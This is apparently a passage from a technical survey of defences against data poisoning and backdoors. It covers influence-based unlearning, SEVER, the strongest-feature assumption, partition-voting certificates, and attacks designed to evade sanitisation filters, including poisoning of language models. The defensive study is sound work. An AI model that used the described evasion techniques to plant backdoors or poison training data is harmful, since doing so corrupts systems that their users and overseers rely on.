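Unlearning hardly changed the quality of summaries of clean documents. But deleting the flagged examples and retraining worked better and took only four minutes longer than unlearning, which took 14. Both methods also need the influence scores, which took another 14 minutes. Unlearning makes more sense for larger models, where Thota and Nilizadeh put the time at about 8 minutes per repair after a 3-hour influence calculation, compared with several hours for each retraining.

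It is unclear how much the influence scores contribute. The checks match the four attacks in the experiment, and no baseline applies them to the whole dataset without the scores. Such a baseline would show whether the scores improve detection or only save time by narrowing the search.

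## What can be guaranteed, and what can an informed attacker do?

Reweighting rarely comes with a guarantee. A defender can prove that a few poisoned examples did not change a particular prediction, but only by splitting the data among many models, which usually lowers accuracy. Robust statistics can limit the average damage but don't rule out a backdoor. An attacker who knows how a score works can often make poison that gets a normal score, although each poisoned example then tends to do less harm.

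### Poison or just unusual data?

The defender sees only samples from q = (1 − ε)p + εr, a mixture of clean data p and poisoned data r. Suppose a collection of 10,000 photographs contains 9,000 ordinary ones, 500 of cats in hats and 500 of dogs with tennis balls, and the defender knows that exactly 5% are poisoned.

| | Ordinary | Cats in hats | Dogs with tennis balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected | 9,000 | 500 | 500 |
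| Right weight if the hats are poison | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right weight if the tennis balls are poison | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both explanations produce the same q, so the defender can't tell them apart without outside information, even with more data or a better algorithm. A trusted set of 100 photographs would probably be enough here, because about five of them would come from whichever group is genuine. Otherwise, the defender has to assume something about the clean data or the attack.

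Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about triggers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They added hats to cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A hat on another animal then pushed the trained model towards "cat". Some triggers need no attacker. Adding a small tennis ball to an image can make a model trained on the ordinary ImageNet data classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers to other images makes a model trained on CIFAR-10 classify them as deer.

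They conclude that every backdoor defence relies on an assumption, stated or unstated, and that each assumption can fail in its own way.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different internal features | The attacker designs poison whose features blend in |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger is something else, such as a hat |
| Training on the poison doesn't help on clean data | Clean-label poison can help |
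| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. A high output means a confident prediction of the example's label. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such example:

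s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some margin δ, than every other feature found in the same number of examples. Strengths are compared when the training set includes a fixed share, usually half, of the examples containing each feature.

Their justification is that a successful backdoor must have a low g with no poison and a high g with all of it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

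Given this assumption, and datamodels that predict the results of retraining accurately enough, they prove that the poisoned examples have a higher estimated strength than any other group of the same size. Finding that group exactly would take too long and require knowing how many poisoned examples there are. The practical version runs many approximate searches for groups of different sizes and scores each example based on how often it appears in the results.

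The experiments covered eight backdoor set-ups on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 small networks trained for each. Deleting the 10% of examples with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retraining raised accuracy on images with the trigger to 83% to 85%, from 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed in one set-up, with 5% of the data poisoned. Half of the poison was enough for a complete backdoor, so one more example added nothing and the trigger's measured strength was about zero. The same redundancy hides a group of poisons from leave-one-out scores. The AUC in a check of the assumption was only 0.61, and training on random 30% subsets instead of halves raised it to 0.99. However, Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by comparing their estimates with the known poison, which a real defender could not do.

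The method picks out a strongest feature even when nobody has attacked the data. The paper's example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, where each extra photograph quickly improves accuracy. In a clean dataset, the defender could end up deleting those photographs.

### What robust statistics can prove

SEVER, a method from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, makes a different assumption, which is that the gradients of clean examples don't vary too much in any direction. It wraps around an ordinary training program and repeats five steps:

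1. Train on the current examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. Stop if the scores are small enough overall. Otherwise draw a random threshold between 0 and the highest score, remove every example that reaches it, and return to step 1.

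An example with score τ survives a round with probability 1 − τ/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score. On average, this is the same as applying the linear weighting curve afresh in each round. In the toy dataset of nine 10s and one poisoned 110, the first guess is 20, so each clean value scores 100 and the poisoned one scores 8,100. SEVER therefore removes the 110 for certain, and each 10 has a 98.8% chance of surviving.

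The third step does nothing when there is one parameter, because there is only one direction, but it matters in large models. Suppose clean gradients have 10,000 independent components, each with a variance of 1, so their typical length is 100. The attacker controls 1% of the examples, and their gradients are like the clean ones but with an extra push of 20 in one shared direction. The poisoned gradients have a typical length of 102, so a filter based on gradient length would hardly detect them. Along the shared direction, however, the variance across all examples is about 5 instead of 1, and a typical poisoned example scores about 390, compared with about 1 for a typical clean one.

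The guarantee has two conditions. At least a share 1 − ε of the examples must be good, and for every possible setting of the parameters, the good gradients must have a variance of at most σ² in any direction. Their average must also lie within σ√ε of the true average gradient on clean data. Then, with a probability of at least 90%, SEVER returns parameters θ for which

‖∇L_P(θ)‖ ≤ γ + Cσ√ε

Here L_P is the expected loss on clean data, γ measures how far from a point with zero gradient the training program stops, and C is an unspecified constant. If the parameters are constrained, the statement differs slightly at the boundary. Cutting the poison rate from 4% to 1% halves the second term. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, whereas the error of most simple methods grows with it.

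If the loss is convex and the parameters lie within a region of radius r, the extra loss on clean data is at most of order (σ√ε + γ)r. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only a small gradient, which does not ensure that the model is good.

None of this rules out a backdoor. In the two-parameter toy model, the backdoored solution a = 1, b = −2 fits every clean image perfectly, so the clean gradient is exactly zero and the guarantee holds. The poisoned images also have zero gradients at that solution, so SEVER cannot detect them.

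A simpler version of SEVER, which removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples, did well in experiments on general damage. On a spam dataset where the error without poison was 3%, its error with 1% poison was at most 7.3% over 96 versions of an attack, while the other defences had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poison, its error stayed below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5% in the worst case. In the bad cases, the model initially classified some of the poison correctly, so those examples had zero gradients until SEVER removed the other poison. A third round brought the error down to 7.4% or less. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often varies strongly in a few directions, which weakens the method's main assumption.

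### Counting votes

A certificate is a proof about a single prediction. It gives a number of training examples that an attacker could add or remove without changing the model's answer to that input. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced, the proof comes from a vote:

1. Assign each training example to one of several partitions, using only the example's own content.
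2. Train a separate classifier on each partition, with a fixed random seed so that the same data always gives the same classifier.
3. Let the classifiers vote on each test input.

Adding or removing one example changes one partition, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 50 classifiers look at a photograph, and 31 vote for "cat", 12 for "dog" and the rest for other animals. Each changed vote can narrow the gap of 19 by two. After nine changes, "cat" still wins by 22 to 21, but after ten it loses by 21 to 22. The certificate is therefore 9. In general, if V₁ and V₂ are the two highest counts, and leaving aside the rule for breaking ties, it is

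⌊(V₁ − V₂ − 1) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so this prediction is safe from four alterations.

The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like, and the defender can compute the guarantee without a clean dataset. If the attacker added no more than nine examples to the data that produced these votes, the clean data would have given the same answer. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

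The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a small part of the data, and the table shows how much this matters. The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still certified with the correct label.

| Dataset | Partitions | Median certificate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
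| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% |

Nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10, while many of the backdoor experiments on that dataset used at least 500 poisoned images. Performance suffers most on rare examples, because a useful feature that appears in only 30 training images will be missing from the training data of about 27 of 50 classifiers.

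Bagging instead trains each classifier on a random subset and gives a bound that holds with high probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example to train several classifiers, assigned by a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If so, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of optimal.

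Certificates are larger when the attacker can change only labels. Every classifier can then use all the images without their labels, and Levine and Feizi certified a median of 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89.0% accuracy. The usual proof assumes that one changed label can flip a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each classifier can withstand. If flipping each vote in the photograph example took three changed labels, the attacker would need 30 to flip ten votes, so the certificate would rise from 9 to 29. On CIFAR-10, this method certified up to 26.5% more changed labels with ten partitions than the usual proof did with 1,000. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks.

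Language models are harder to certify because one changed word affects all the words after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble choose a different valid tool call. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, but running all 500 copies in turn took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Certificates for longer free text were much weaker. With 20 partitions and plain voting, the certified part of an answer averaged about six tokens against one poisoned example and half a token against nine.

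### Why weights give no certificate

A vote limits how much one example can change the result, whatever its content, but a weight usually does not, because the attacker can choose an example with a stronger effect. In the toy dataset, giving the planted 110 a weight of 0.1 lowers the estimate from 20 to 11.1. If the attacker plants 1,010 instead and it still gets a weight of 0.1, the estimate is 21.

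Partitioning solves this. Suppose we divide the ten values into five pairs and take the median of the pairs' averages. Four pairs average 10 and the fifth averages 60, so the median is 10. It stays at 10 even if the poisoned value is 1,010 or a million.

Some weighting rules, such as the Gamma formula, limit the influence of extreme values, but these rules fail when a network can learn to fit the poison. The poison also affects the model that computes the scores, so one planted example can change the weights of many clean ones.

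Importance reweighting is compatible with a partition-based certificate if the defender computes the weights separately within each partition. The certificate holds for any training procedure that depends only on the partition's own data and, optionally, a fixed trusted set from outside the training data. Scoring the whole dataset first would break the proof, because one poisoned example could then alter every classifier.

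### When the attacker knows the score

Most scores measure something that tends to accompany poison, such as a high loss or unusual features. The attacker only needs the poison to make the model misbehave, so an attacker who knows the score can use harmful examples that lack the measured property, if any exist. The defender then removes clean data instead. For example, if 1% of a dataset is poisoned and a filter deletes 20% of the data without catching any poison, the poison rate rises to 1.25%.

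Impact scores are a little different because they are meant to measure the harm itself. With an exact score and the right query, a poison that scores zero would be harmless, at least on its own. In practice, defenders have only estimates and often use the wrong query, and an attacker can exploit both to some extent. There has been little testing of this, although Hammoudeh and Lowd's detector still worked fairly well when they altered an attack to lower its influence scores.

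*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), a classic study, tested five filters that delete anomalous examples, using measures such as distance to class averages, nearest neighbours and training loss. Attacks designed to evade such filters raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, with 3% added poison. The poisoned examples did not need to look unusual or have a high loss. Stronger regularisation sometimes made the attacks more damaging, because the model was less able to fit the few poisoned examples separately from the rest. This is a reason for caution about using weight decay to make the effect of sample weights last, though the experiments tested attacks that raise overall error, not backdoors.

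Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found similar problems in models that predict numbers. Their attacker doesn't know which defence is in use and balances damage against the risk of detection. They tested SEVER, Huber regression and TRIM (a form of trimmed-loss training) on four datasets. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defended linear models had larger errors than a model with no defence. These defences are designed for poison with large errors or gradients, so when the poison has neither, they discard genuine data.

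Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty that combines the noise in the data with the uncertainty about the model's parameters. It rejects points that lie too far outside this margin. Poison that doesn't fit the clean pattern increases the estimated noise and widens the margin, so the method tends to keep more genuine points than one that must reject a fixed share. BayesClean needs neither a trusted set nor an estimate of the poison rate.

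BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, and about as well at low rates against attacks that were not built to avoid detection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues have in mind networks of identical sensors with the same security flaw, where such high rates may be realistic, but the rates in most other work on poisoning are far lower. When applied to neural networks, BayesClean sometimes increased their errors. The attacks were not designed to get past BayesClean in particular, so its performance against an informed attacker is unknown.

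*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack on language models that survived eleven data-level defences. These included word counts, judgements by another language model, paraphrasing and several searches for outliers, but none used influence scores. Some of the same filters caught older attacks. In the main experiments all the training data was poisoned, so reweighting would have had no clean examples to favour.

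### Making attacks more expensive

A defence without a guarantee can still be useful if it forces attackers to work harder. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the five filters, because the attacks' designers had ignored defences. In the regression study, hiding the poisoned points made each one less harmful, so the attacker needed more of them.

Voting also helps against attacks too large for it to certify against. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a set of human preferences, far more than voting over 20 partitions could ever certify against. In the case where the single model did worst, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against that model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble.

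Some newer defences look for properties that an attack can't easily do without. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a small set of poisons must together influence the model strongly, which usually means repeating a pattern. Its filter for image-text data looks for signs of this repetition without training the model. Over 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It still failed against some attackers who knew exactly how it worked, and it removed clean data even when there was no poison.

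*SAGE* (2026) describes a defence that compares training examples with a few verified clean and poisoned ones. An attacker could evade it by making the poisons less alike, but each poison would then probably contribute less to the attack. The paper leaves testing this to future work.

A filter can force an attacker to plant more poisoned documents, but how many more depends on how the attacker responds. If an attack needs 250 of them to remain after filtering, a filter that catches 98.4% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant about 15,600. If the attacker finds a way to cut the filter's recall to 50%, 500 are enough.
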